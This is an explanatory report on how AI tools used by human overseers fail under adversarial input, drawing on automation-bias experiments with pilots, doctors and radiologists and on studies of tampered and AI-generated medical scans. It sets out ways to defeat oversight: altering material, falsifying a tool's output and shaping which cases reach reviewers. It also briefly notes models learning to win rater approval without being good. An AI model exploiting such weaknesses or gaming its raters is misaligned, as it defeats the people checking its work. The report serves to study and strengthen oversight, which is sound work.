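# Do AI tools for human overseers fail gracefully or catastrophically under adversarial input?

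## What graceful and catastrophic failure mean for an oversight tool

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check, judge or approve what an AI system, or someone using one, has produced. These people, called overseers, include physicians who read scans that software has already classified, contractors who rate a chatbot's answers, and programmers who approve the commands a coding program proposes to run. Overseers increasingly use assistive tools, which are interfaces or additional AI models meant to improve their judgment. Such a tool might highlight suspicious passages, explain a verdict, criticise an answer, argue a case or raise a warning.

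These tools can help a good deal when they are right, but it is less clear how they affect the overseer's judgment when they are wrong, especially under adversarial input. Adversarial input is material that someone has chosen or altered so that the tool, the overseer or both reach a wrong judgment. A tool fails gracefully if an overseer using it on such input does about as well as a person with no tool, and catastrophically if the overseer does far worse.

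People rely on assistive tools partly because there is too much to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the situation of someone supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task by itself. The agent generates plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and it repeatedly stops to ask for permission. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a state known as approval fatigue. They are also using the agent to do their own work, and every careful check takes time away from that work.

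The other reason is that some outputs, such as a very long document or a large program, may be too difficult for a person to judge alone. Scalable oversight is the family of methods that use AI to help people supervise systems more capable than they are. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) lists AI critics and debates between AIs among the proposed methods. Developers also use human ratings to train models, so a rater who approves a bad answer helps to produce more like it.

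### Automation bias and overreliance

The worry that an aid can make its user less vigilant is older than modern AI. In the 1990s, psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits, where computers were taking over tasks such as calculating routes and detecting malfunctions. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which their instruments could mislead them. They used "automation bias" for the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", relying on the machine's signal instead of checking for themselves.

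Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when people follow a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it or despite having contrary information.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both errors in the laboratory. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for events that required a button press. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

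The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it. But on the six unannounced events, the aided students missed 2.44 on average and the unaided students only 0.18. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The aided students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated the aid, so excessive trust does not explain why they relied on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. Time pressure or workload can make a person rely on a tool they do not much trust.

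Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, two human-factors researchers, called these "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997. A study needs to measure both, because a remedy for one can cause the other. For example, a label that makes people suspicious of everything a tool produces will reduce overreliance, but it will also lead them to reject good advice.

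Counting how often people agree with the tool is also not enough. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person who agrees may have reached the same answer alone. Some experiments therefore record people's answers before and after they see the advice, while others compare people who see the advice with a separate group that never does.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough, because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias.

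A second experiment by Skitka partly supports their doubt. Students who received explicit training about the two errors made 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 for students with the ordinary instructions. The training had no effect on omission errors. This makes some sense, because a person who knows about the bias can double-check an instruction but has nothing to check when the aid gives none.

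### Kinds of pressure and where they act

Skitka planted the errors in these experiments and did not choose them to fool anyone in particular. Other studies use mistakes that a tool makes by itself, and a few use material optimised to mislead. Results from one of these settings may not hold in another.

Natural errors are the tool's ordinary mistakes, and they tend to occur on cases that people also find hard. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on safety-related questions. Unaided people were right on about 76% of the questions that one AI model answered correctly and on 36.7% of those it got wrong. A study of natural errors shows how a tool behaves in everyday use. But unless researchers compare the tool's users with unaided people on the same questions, the users can look careless for mistakes they would have made anyway.

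Planting errors gives experimenters more control. They can choose how often the tool is wrong and, as Skitka did, place the errors on cases that people normally get right, so that any harm from the tool is easy to see. But planted errors may be cruder or more frequent than a real tool's errors, and people may notice the pattern.

Optimised material comes from a process that searches for whatever gets past the tool or the overseer. The process can be an attacker repeatedly altering a document until a detector passes it, or it can be training. A model rewarded whenever a human rater approves its answer may learn to produce answers that look good without being good, even though nobody intended to deceive the rater. Results on natural and planted errors probably overstate how well the tool or overseer will handle optimised material, because the search discards the errors that people would have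 caught.

Any of these pressures can act in three places:

- **The material under review.** Someone alters the scan, the document or the program code. The tool may be working exactly as its makers intended and still give a wrong reading. Sometimes the alteration deceives the overseer directly as well.
- **The tool's output.** The material is sound, but the highlights, the explanation or the warning is false. This can happen because someone has tampered with the tool, or because the model that writes the explanation is arguing for a wrong answer.
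- **The choice of cases.** Neither the material nor the tool has changed, but the overseer receives a different mix of cases, with more of those on which the tool fails.

The choice of which cases people see is easy to overlook because every item shown may be genuine. It can also do harm without an attacker. One common way to save human effort is to send people only cases where an AI model reports low confidence. Shi and colleagues warn that this filter may keep the model's confident mistakes from ever reaching human review. Such filtering matters more as agents take on longer tasks, because the overseer may see only the steps where the agent stops for approval.

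### What an average can hide

A single accuracy figure for people working with a tool combines two quite different situations. Tool-right cases are those on which the tool points to the correct answer, and tool-wrong cases are those on which it points to a wrong one. If *p* is the share of tool-right cases, then:

*assisted accuracy = p × accuracy on tool-right cases + (1 − p) × accuracy on tool-wrong cases*

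When *p* is high, the tool-wrong cases carry little weight. People's accuracy on them can collapse while the total stays level or even rises.

This happened in one of the conditions that Shi and colleagues tested. The aid was an AI model that split each question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could then edit. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% without the aid to 64.5% with it. Accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that the underlying model answered correctly on its own, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that the model got wrong. The aid looks mildly helpful if judged only by overall accuracy, but it made people much less likely to correct the model's mistakes.

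The researchers describe these numbers as comparisons between conditions, not as proof of cause. They also sorted the questions by answers the model gave separately, which did not always match the advice a given person saw.

The formula also shows that an adversary can remove a tool's benefit by making the tool right less often. If *g* is the gain on cases where the tool is right and *l* is the loss on cases where it is wrong, the tool's net benefit over unaided people is *p × g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*, which reaches zero when *p* equals *l* / (*g* + *l*). With a gain of 11.5 points and a loss of 14.4, that break-even point is about 56%. The model in this example was right on about 63% of the questions, not far above break-even. If someone altered the material or the mix of cases so that the model was right only 30% of the time, the same people would do six to seven points worse with the aid than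 without it.

That calculation holds the two accuracies fixed, which makes the tool look better than it should. An adversary who can choose among many possible errors will prefer the convincing ones, which will also lower accuracy on cases where the tool is wrong.

Many adversaries would need to change *p* only slightly. Someone who wants a piece of malicious code approved cares only about that decision. If one case in a thousand is an attack, the attacks can change the overseer's average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if they all succeed. Evaluations of oversight tools should therefore report the overseer's accuracy separately for cases where the tool is wrong.

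### Judging how badly a tool has failed

An evaluation also needs a baseline for that accuracy. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose two standards for successful oversight: people working with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than unaided people. The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did in their experiment, where physicians working with the AI did worse than the AI alone while it was reliable and worse than unaided physicians once it became unreliable.

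Over a whole workload, it is sensible to expect an overseer using the tool to be more accurate than the tool alone, because otherwise the overseer adds cost and little else. That comparison is uninformative on cases where the tool is wrong, since the tool's accuracy there is zero by definition and one correct human judgment is enough to beat it. The important comparison is with the same kind of people judging the same cases without the tool.

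An oversight tool fails gracefully when, on cases it gets wrong, overseers using it do about as well as they would without it. It fails catastrophically when they do far worse, usually without noticing that the tool is wrong. Noticing matters because an overseer who suspects the tool can ignore it, switch it off or ask a colleague.

"Far below" has no natural cut-off, so it helps to have a number. The share of correct judgments lost, measured on tool-wrong cases, is:

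*(unaided accuracy − assisted accuracy) / unaided accuracy*

This report uses this measure to compare studies with very different tasks, but it is not an established one. A value of zero means that the wrong tool did no harm, and a value of 100% means that people got wrong every answer they would otherwise have got right. The value is negative if people do better with the wrong tool than with none, which could happen if an odd-looking output prompts them to look harder.

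The share lost is about 40% for the aid that split questions into smaller tasks. It is about 39% for the unannounced events in Skitka's study, where unaided students caught 5.82 of the six and aided students caught 3.56. But final performance was very different, since Skitka's aided students still caught well over half of the events, while the people in the other study were right on only about a fifth of the questions. The share measures only how much performance dropped with the tool, so the raw accuracies need to be reported with it.

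The share of unaided accuracy lost can also understate the harm, because it ignores guessing. People who guess on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, so a tool that lowers overseers' accuracy from 60% to 50% has removed their whole advantage over guessing, yet the share lost is only 17%. When unaided accuracy is very low, a small change in the number of correct answers can change the share a lot.

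The unaided baseline may change over time. Mitchell and colleagues revive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" argument that the more a machine does, the more its operator's skills decline, and the less able that person is to take over when the machine fails. An experiment that compares people new to a tool with people who have never had one cannot capture this decline. After a year of daily use, people might do worse without the tool than they did at the start.

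Scalable oversight is meant for tasks that people cannot judge well alone. On such tasks, a tool could fail gracefully, in the sense used here, and still leave the overseer with little better than a guess. Graceful failure is therefore a minimum requirement, and for the hardest tasks it may not be nearly enough.

### When many overseers share one tool

Organisations often protect themselves against individual mistakes by asking several people. If three reviewers each err independently on 20% of cases, a majority vote will be wrong only about 10% of the time, and all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

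That protection depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all three consult the same tool, then when the tool is wrong, it pushes them towards the same wrong answer. Suppose each reviewer is wrong on 60% of these cases. The majority will then be wrong on about 65% of them, so the vote is worse than asking one person. Their agreement will also look like confirmation to anyone who sees only the result.

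Skitka's second experiment tested a small version of this safeguard. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a second student helped monitor the same display and automated aid. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, and only the first could press the buttons, so the result does not rule out better forms of teamwork. But it does suggest that adding a second person helps less when both people are watching the same aid.

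Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same concern about whole institutions. Hospitals or infrastructure operators that buy the same AI system share its weaknesses, so one fault can cause trouble in many places at once. An attacker can probably also reuse an input that defeats the tool in one organisation to defeat it in others.

Replacing some of the people with a second AI model may not restore the variety of mistakes. In the data of Shi and colleagues, the errors of two models from different companies, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the errors of unaided people and a model. People were the more useful check on a model because they made different mistakes, but with either aid the researchers tested, their mistakes overlapped more with the model's.

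## Doctors using a diagnostic AI that stops working

Doctors listen to a patient's heart partly to check for murmurs, extra noises that can be a sign of disease. Schlicker and colleagues studied what happens when an AI that helps with this task gets steadily worse. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and could replay a recording as often as they liked while watching a picture of the sound.

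The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture also came from a different recording than the sound, a further sign that something was badly wrong.

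The researchers planted these errors but did not choose them to be convincing. An AI in a hospital could fail in the same way because of a technical fault, a change in the hospital's patients or a cyberattack.

### How far accuracy fell

With the AI's advice, participants were right on 81.5% of recordings in the first block and 58.3% in the last. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have rejected its advice 58.3% of the time. Their score was far better than the AI's 0%, but guessing would have scored about 50%, since half of the recordings were normal and half abnormal.

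Half of the participants, chosen at random, classified each recording alone before they saw the AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers, which serve as an unaided baseline, did not get significantly worse from block to block. From the second block onwards, accuracy with the AI was below this baseline. The mismatch between sound and picture was already there when participants gave their first answers, so it probably does not by itself explain why their final answers got worse.

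The article plots this baseline without printing its values, so calculating the share of correct judgments lost requires an assumption. In the last block, the participants who had first answered alone were right on 52.1% of recordings after seeing the advice, barely above the level of guessing. If they had been right on 70% alone, the advice reduced their correct judgments by 26%, or by 35% if they had been right on 80%.

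The design leaves some doubt about the cause. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones, although the stable first answers suggest that neither had a large effect. Everyone also heard the same ten recordings in each block. The researchers had tested the recordings beforehand to make the blocks similarly difficult, but the particular recordings could still explain some of the difference between blocks.

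The failure was also unusually abrupt, since the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases. A real fault might come and go, or affect only one group of patients, and doctors would probably find that harder to spot. Doctors in practice would also have less time per case than the participants had. But they could examine the patient and order further tests, which might help them catch the AI's mistakes.

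### How few participants noticed

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 participants (37.5%) reported a decline.

This is surprising, given that participants rejected more than half of the recommendations in the last block. But a doctor can repeatedly disagree with an AI about heart sounds without concluding that it has broken down. In a hospital, reporting the fault can protect all patients, not just the one whose recommendation the doctor overrides.

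*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and diagnostic AI, describes a hospital AI whose poor performance went unrecognised. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers independently checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they are poorly placed to judge how a model performs across a population. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor these systems as well, because they can track results across many patients.

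Participants in the heart-sound experiment may have had difficulty partly because they were not told the correct diagnosis and so could not check their answers. But learning what happened to the patient may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give an experimental drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

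The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. The labels affected which patients the physicians treated, and therefore which evidence they saw. Vinas and colleagues did not include physicians who worked without labels, so the experiment does not show how much better unaided physicians would have done.

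### Making doctors answer first

Participants had to classify a recording before they saw the AI's recommendation. This measured the baseline, but it is also a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves before they can rely on a tool. The hope is that someone who has already examined the evidence will treat the AI's advice as a second opinion and spot mistakes more quickly.

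An earlier paper, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation. But the better people performed with a design, the less they tended to like and trust it. The benefit of cognitive forcing was greatest for people who scored highly on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

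Cognitive forcing did not help in the heart-sound experiment, although the researchers had predicted it would. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were right on 52.1% of recordings, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first.

The experiment is better evidence that cognitive forcing offers little protection than that it makes things worse. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. A standard test on the published averages suggests that a gap this large would turn up by chance about 9% of the time if the order made no difference. Across all four blocks, the two groups performed about equally well.

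Using the AI as a second opinion might offer little protection against a tool that is always wrong, plausibly because such a tool disagrees only with correct answers. In the last block, the AI contradicted participants whenever their first answer was right and agreed whenever it was wrong, so anyone who changed their answer because of the AI lowered their score.

### Why participants doubted themselves

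Schlicker and colleagues propose that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Participants rated both on five-point scales. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers had fallen significantly by the third block, even though those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The researchers suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question their own judgment when they should have questioned the AI.

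The doctors had some reason to defer to the AI at first. A doctor who judges 75% of recordings correctly alone, and believes the AI's advertised accuracy of 96%, should usually defer when the two disagree. If the AI is that accurate and their errors are independent, they should disagree on 27% of recordings, and the AI should be right in eight out of nine of those disagreements.

But in the last block, the same doctor would disagree with the AI on about 75% of recordings, nearly three times as often as expected. That should make the doctor suspect that the AI has changed. It could also mean that the recordings have become harder or that the doctor is having a bad day, and the fall in confidence indicates that many participants leaned towards explanations like these. The advertised accuracy was therefore part of the problem, and hospitals that quote a tool's test results to reassure doctors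 may make a later failure harder to recognise.

The evidence that confidence fell *faster* than trust is weaker, and the researchers call this explanation tentative. By the last block, average trust and average confidence in the final answer had dropped by almost the same amount, 0.37 and 0.35 points. Trust ratings also varied much more from person to person, and participants gave them only after every fifth recording, so a real decline in trust could have taken longer to show up in the statistics.

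It is also unclear whether doctors deferred because the advice came from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If that result generalizes, some of what researchers call automation bias may be the same difficulty people have in rejecting a confident colleague's advice.

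### Why the results of other studies are hard to compare

Several other experiments have given doctors wrong advice, and some of their results look much worse. But the experiments use different baselines, so their headline figures do not measure the same thing.

The best-known study is probably *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

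The difference is huge, but it probably combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists who read without AI, so the harm can't be measured separately. Even so, it was probably large. If inexperienced radiologists could have rated only half of these mammograms correctly alone, wrong suggestions would still have reduced their correct ratings by 60%.

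A similar problem affects *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of chatbot advice that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

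Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the unmodified ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This difference is an average over all six cases, including the three where both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

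Qazi and colleagues compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without the chatbot, so some of the difference could be help that the physicians with flawed advice missed out on, rather than harm. Sánchez reports that in another trial, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. If the chatbot's good advice helped as little in Pakistan, most of the 14 points would be harm, but the two trials used different physicians, cases and models.

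Sánchez notes that every physician in the trial had taken a course on AI. They still made more mistakes, which some take as a reason for pessimism about training, but untrained physicians might have done even worse.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller automation bias rate of 7% in cancer pathology. The researchers asked 28 specialists to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the estimates with predictions from a working AI that made natural errors. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of genetic test.

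The 7% comes from 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, in which a specialist who had been right without the AI followed its wrong prediction to the wrong side of the threshold. But the 560 include all the assessments on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI was wrong about five of the 20 images, the 38 errors would be 27% of the assessments of those images.

The unaided baseline in this study also has a weakness. People sometimes give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens. Some of the 38 changes might therefore have occurred without the AI, as might some of the 29 cases in which a specialist moved from a wrong answer to a correct one along with the AI. Without a correction for this, harmful changes outnumber helpful ones, even though the AI brought the specialists' estimates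 closer to the truth on average.

In a trial of a different pathology system, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell in only 0.6% of 5,264 assisted observations. Those observations include all the cases where the AI was right, so the low rate does not show that pathologists are good at rejecting its mistakes.

### Studies that include unaided doctors

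A few studies do allow a direct comparison with unaided doctors on cases that the AI gets wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, first had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease on their own. The physicians could then change their answers after seeing one from an AI that searches medical literature and cites its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

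The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians were right in 48 of these 92 before they saw its answer and in 31 afterwards, so they lost 35% of their correct judgments. They abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, but only 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. These physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which is further evidence that cognitive forcing is not enough.

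Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who examined 60 mammograms with and without prompts from an AI. The researchers had chosen mammograms on which the AI made many errors. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The readers' misses were omission errors, like those of Skitka's students, who missed unannounced events.

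The loss was smaller in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). On cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians' diagnoses were right 63% of the time without it and 53% with it, a relative loss of 16%. The study also tested selective prediction, in which an AI gives no output when it is unsure. This brought clinicians' accuracy on those cases back to 62%, but it also led them to miss more conditions that patients had. Selective prediction would presumably not help when an AI is confident and wrong, which is what an attacker would try to cause.

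These losses matter, but doctors still made more than half of the correct judgments they would have made alone. None of the errors in these studies came from someone trying to fool the doctors, for example by altering the scans.

### Whether experience protects doctors

In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions much better than inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups scored about 80%, so the difference in skill showed only when the AI was wrong. But even the most experienced group did far worse with wrong suggestions than with correct ones.

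Rosbach and colleagues also found that experience modestly reduced reliance on the AI. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.51, and specialists with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, other things being equal. Specialists relied on the AI more under the time pressure of a ten-second countdown. They did not follow the AI to the wrong side of the threshold any more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

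*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result, from a test of an AI that highlights signs of autism in medical records and suggests a diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.7% of the time. However, the percentages imply only four such decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. When the AI was right, the trained clinicians were right less often than the trainees, at 56.3% against 68.8%. With numbers this small, that could be chance, but experienced people may resist bad advice partly because they pay less attention to all advice.

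In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, experience made no detectable difference. That may be because the sample contained few experienced physicians, and 22 of the 48 participants reported no professional experience. Or years in medicine may matter less than skill at the particular task. A radiologist reads mammograms every day, whereas Schlicker's participants came from many specialties and, on average, rated their own ability to interpret heart sounds as middling.

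## Radiologists reading scans that have been tampered with

In most of the experiments above, the patient's data were genuine and only the AI's advice was wrong, so a careful doctor could still get the right answer from the data. That may not be possible if someone alters a scan before the software and the radiologist see it.

An adversarial image is one that someone has made or altered so that an AI model will misread it. Some alterations change the model's output but are too faint for people to see. Others change what the scan shows, by adding a fake tumour or removing a real one.

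Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that an expert may catch invisible tampering more easily than visible tampering. If software reports cancer in a breast that looks healthy, the radiologist can see that the report does not match the image. When tampering visibly changes the scan, the software correctly describes a false image, and a competent radiologist will probably describe it the same way.

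Even an invisible change is easy to catch only if radiologists form their own opinion of the scan. The scan is still readable but the AI's advice is wrong, the same situation in which automation bias misled many of the doctors described above.

### Lung scans with nodules added or removed

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested visible changes to CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. The researchers trained an AI program to add or remove lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. They trained it to produce realistic tissue and did not tune it to fool any particular reader. They hired three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to read the scans, and ran the scans through a screening model that had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

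The radiologists first read 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. Nodules had been added to 30 of the scans, and all nodules had been removed from another 30. The other 20 were genuine, 10 of them with cancer. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan.

The radiologists reached the right diagnosis in 59 of 60 readings of genuine scans (98%), but in 6% of readings of altered ones. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. The researchers' summary gives this last figure as 94%, not 90%.

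Mirsky and colleagues attribute the radiologists' few correct answers on altered scans mainly to human error, such as overlooking a fake nodule, so these answers do not show that the radiologists were suspicious. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise in one scan and the others mentioned nothing. The radiologists thought a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

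The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with nodules removed. Each figure comes from only 15 readings, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. A warning would plausibly help more with added nodules, because a suspicious reader can examine a nodule more closely, while a removed nodule leaves only normal-looking tissue. Skitka's training likewise reduced only commission errors.

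The warning also led the radiologists to mistake some genuine findings for fakes. They had little confidence in their decisions, and Mirsky and colleagues suggest that radiologists who are this unsure may not report their suspicions.

The quality of the forgery made a large difference. In a separate test, one of the radiologists examined ten genuine scans mixed with ten into which a simpler program had pasted a tumour from another patient. The radiologist recognised all ten fakes but also labelled three genuine scans as fake. Testing only with these crude forgeries would have made radiologists seem hard to fool.

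### Why agreement can be false reassurance

The published counts from the first 80 scans suggest that the software would not give a hospital a useful second opinion on a suspicious scan.

The screening model made no mistakes on the genuine scans, and the radiologists agreed with it in 59 of 60 readings. On the scans with added nodules, the model wrongly diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients, and the radiologists agreed with it in 89 of 90 readings. On the scans with nodules removed, the model found cancer in only four of 30 patients, so the radiologist and the model must both have missed it in at least 69 of 90 readings.

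Across all the altered scans, then, a radiologist and the model agreed on the wrong answer in at least 88% of readings. When they agreed on a genuine scan, they were always right, but the hospital could not have told from their agreement whether a scan was genuine or altered.

Asking another radiologist would probably not have helped either. The three radiologists agreed closely, and Mirsky and colleagues concluded that adding more would be unlikely to change the results. Overseers who share a tool tend to make the same mistakes, but these radiologists did so without a shared tool, because they all saw the same altered scans.

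Alterations that fool only the software call for different safeguards from those that also fool the radiologist. In the first case, a radiologist who reads the scan independently will often disagree with the software, and the hospital can investigate. In the second, the two will agree, and a hospital that treats agreement as confirmation will be very confident in the diagnosis the attacker chose.

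More recent work confirms that one edit can affect both people and software. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds signs of disease to real chest X-rays, to find and correct weaknesses in diagnostic models. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images to be realistic. The edits also raised the models' estimates of how likely the patient was to have the added disease. They raised the estimates for other diseases too, so an attentive radiologist might notice something is wrong when the software reports problems that the image does not show.

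### Training radiologists to spot altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues studied whether training could help. They built a model to detect breast cancer in mammograms, then used AI to make cancerous images look healthy and healthy images look cancerous. Of the 363 test images that the model had classified correctly, 251 (69.1%) fooled it once altered. Removing cancer fooled the model in 42 of 44 cases, and adding it did so in 209 of 319.

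Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and labelled each one real, not real or unsure. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Experience did not seem to help, since the best performer had seven years of it and the worst had 14.

For training, the specialists studied 100 altered images, each next to the original and an image of the difference between the two. They received no other guidance. They then repeated the test with 440 new images.

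The training did not make the five specialists more accurate as a group. Their overall accuracy averaged 64% both before and after. Zhou and colleagues consider the training promising because two specialists recognised many more altered images afterwards. One improved from 35% to 51% with almost no loss of accuracy on genuine images. The other improved from 51% to 65%, but correctly identified only 49% of genuine images, down from 65%, so this person had mostly become more suspicious. The least experienced specialist got worse, recognising 27% of altered images instead of 44%. Five people are too few to rule out a benefit, and training with expert guidance might work better.

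Suspicion also led the specialists to doubt genuine scans. In an earlier session, they had labelled 100 genuine mammograms without knowing whether any were fake, and three of the five recognised 60% or fewer as real.

The specialists judged only whether each image was real, so these figures are not rates of misdiagnosis. A specialist might miss an alteration and still give the right diagnosis, for example because the added tissue looks harmless.

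### How well radiologists detect newer fakes

Altering a scan has since become much easier. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose AI image editors can now add or remove subtle signs of disease in real scans by following written instructions. But most of the recent studies of radiologists have used images that AI generated from scratch.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) described one of these studies, by Tordjman and colleagues, in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Seventeen radiologists from six countries first diagnosed 154 X-rays and rated their quality, without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them. Only seven of the 17 noticed that some images were AI-generated, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. After the researchers told them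 this, they distinguished real from fake images with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and their years of experience made no difference.

A larger study by Cronshaw and Williams found much the same. According to AuntMinnie's report on the study, *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, 182 radiologists recognised 75% of 20 AI-generated images and 83.4% of ten real ones. Results varied a lot from image to image, and only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing fake, a head CT scan.

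These figures probably overstate how well radiologists would detect tampering, because an image made from scratch has more places where something can look wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested four radiologists on images from newer generators. The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the fake chest X-rays made from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made from a real, healthy X-ray. The second method is closer to tampering, since it keeps much of the original anatomy and texture.

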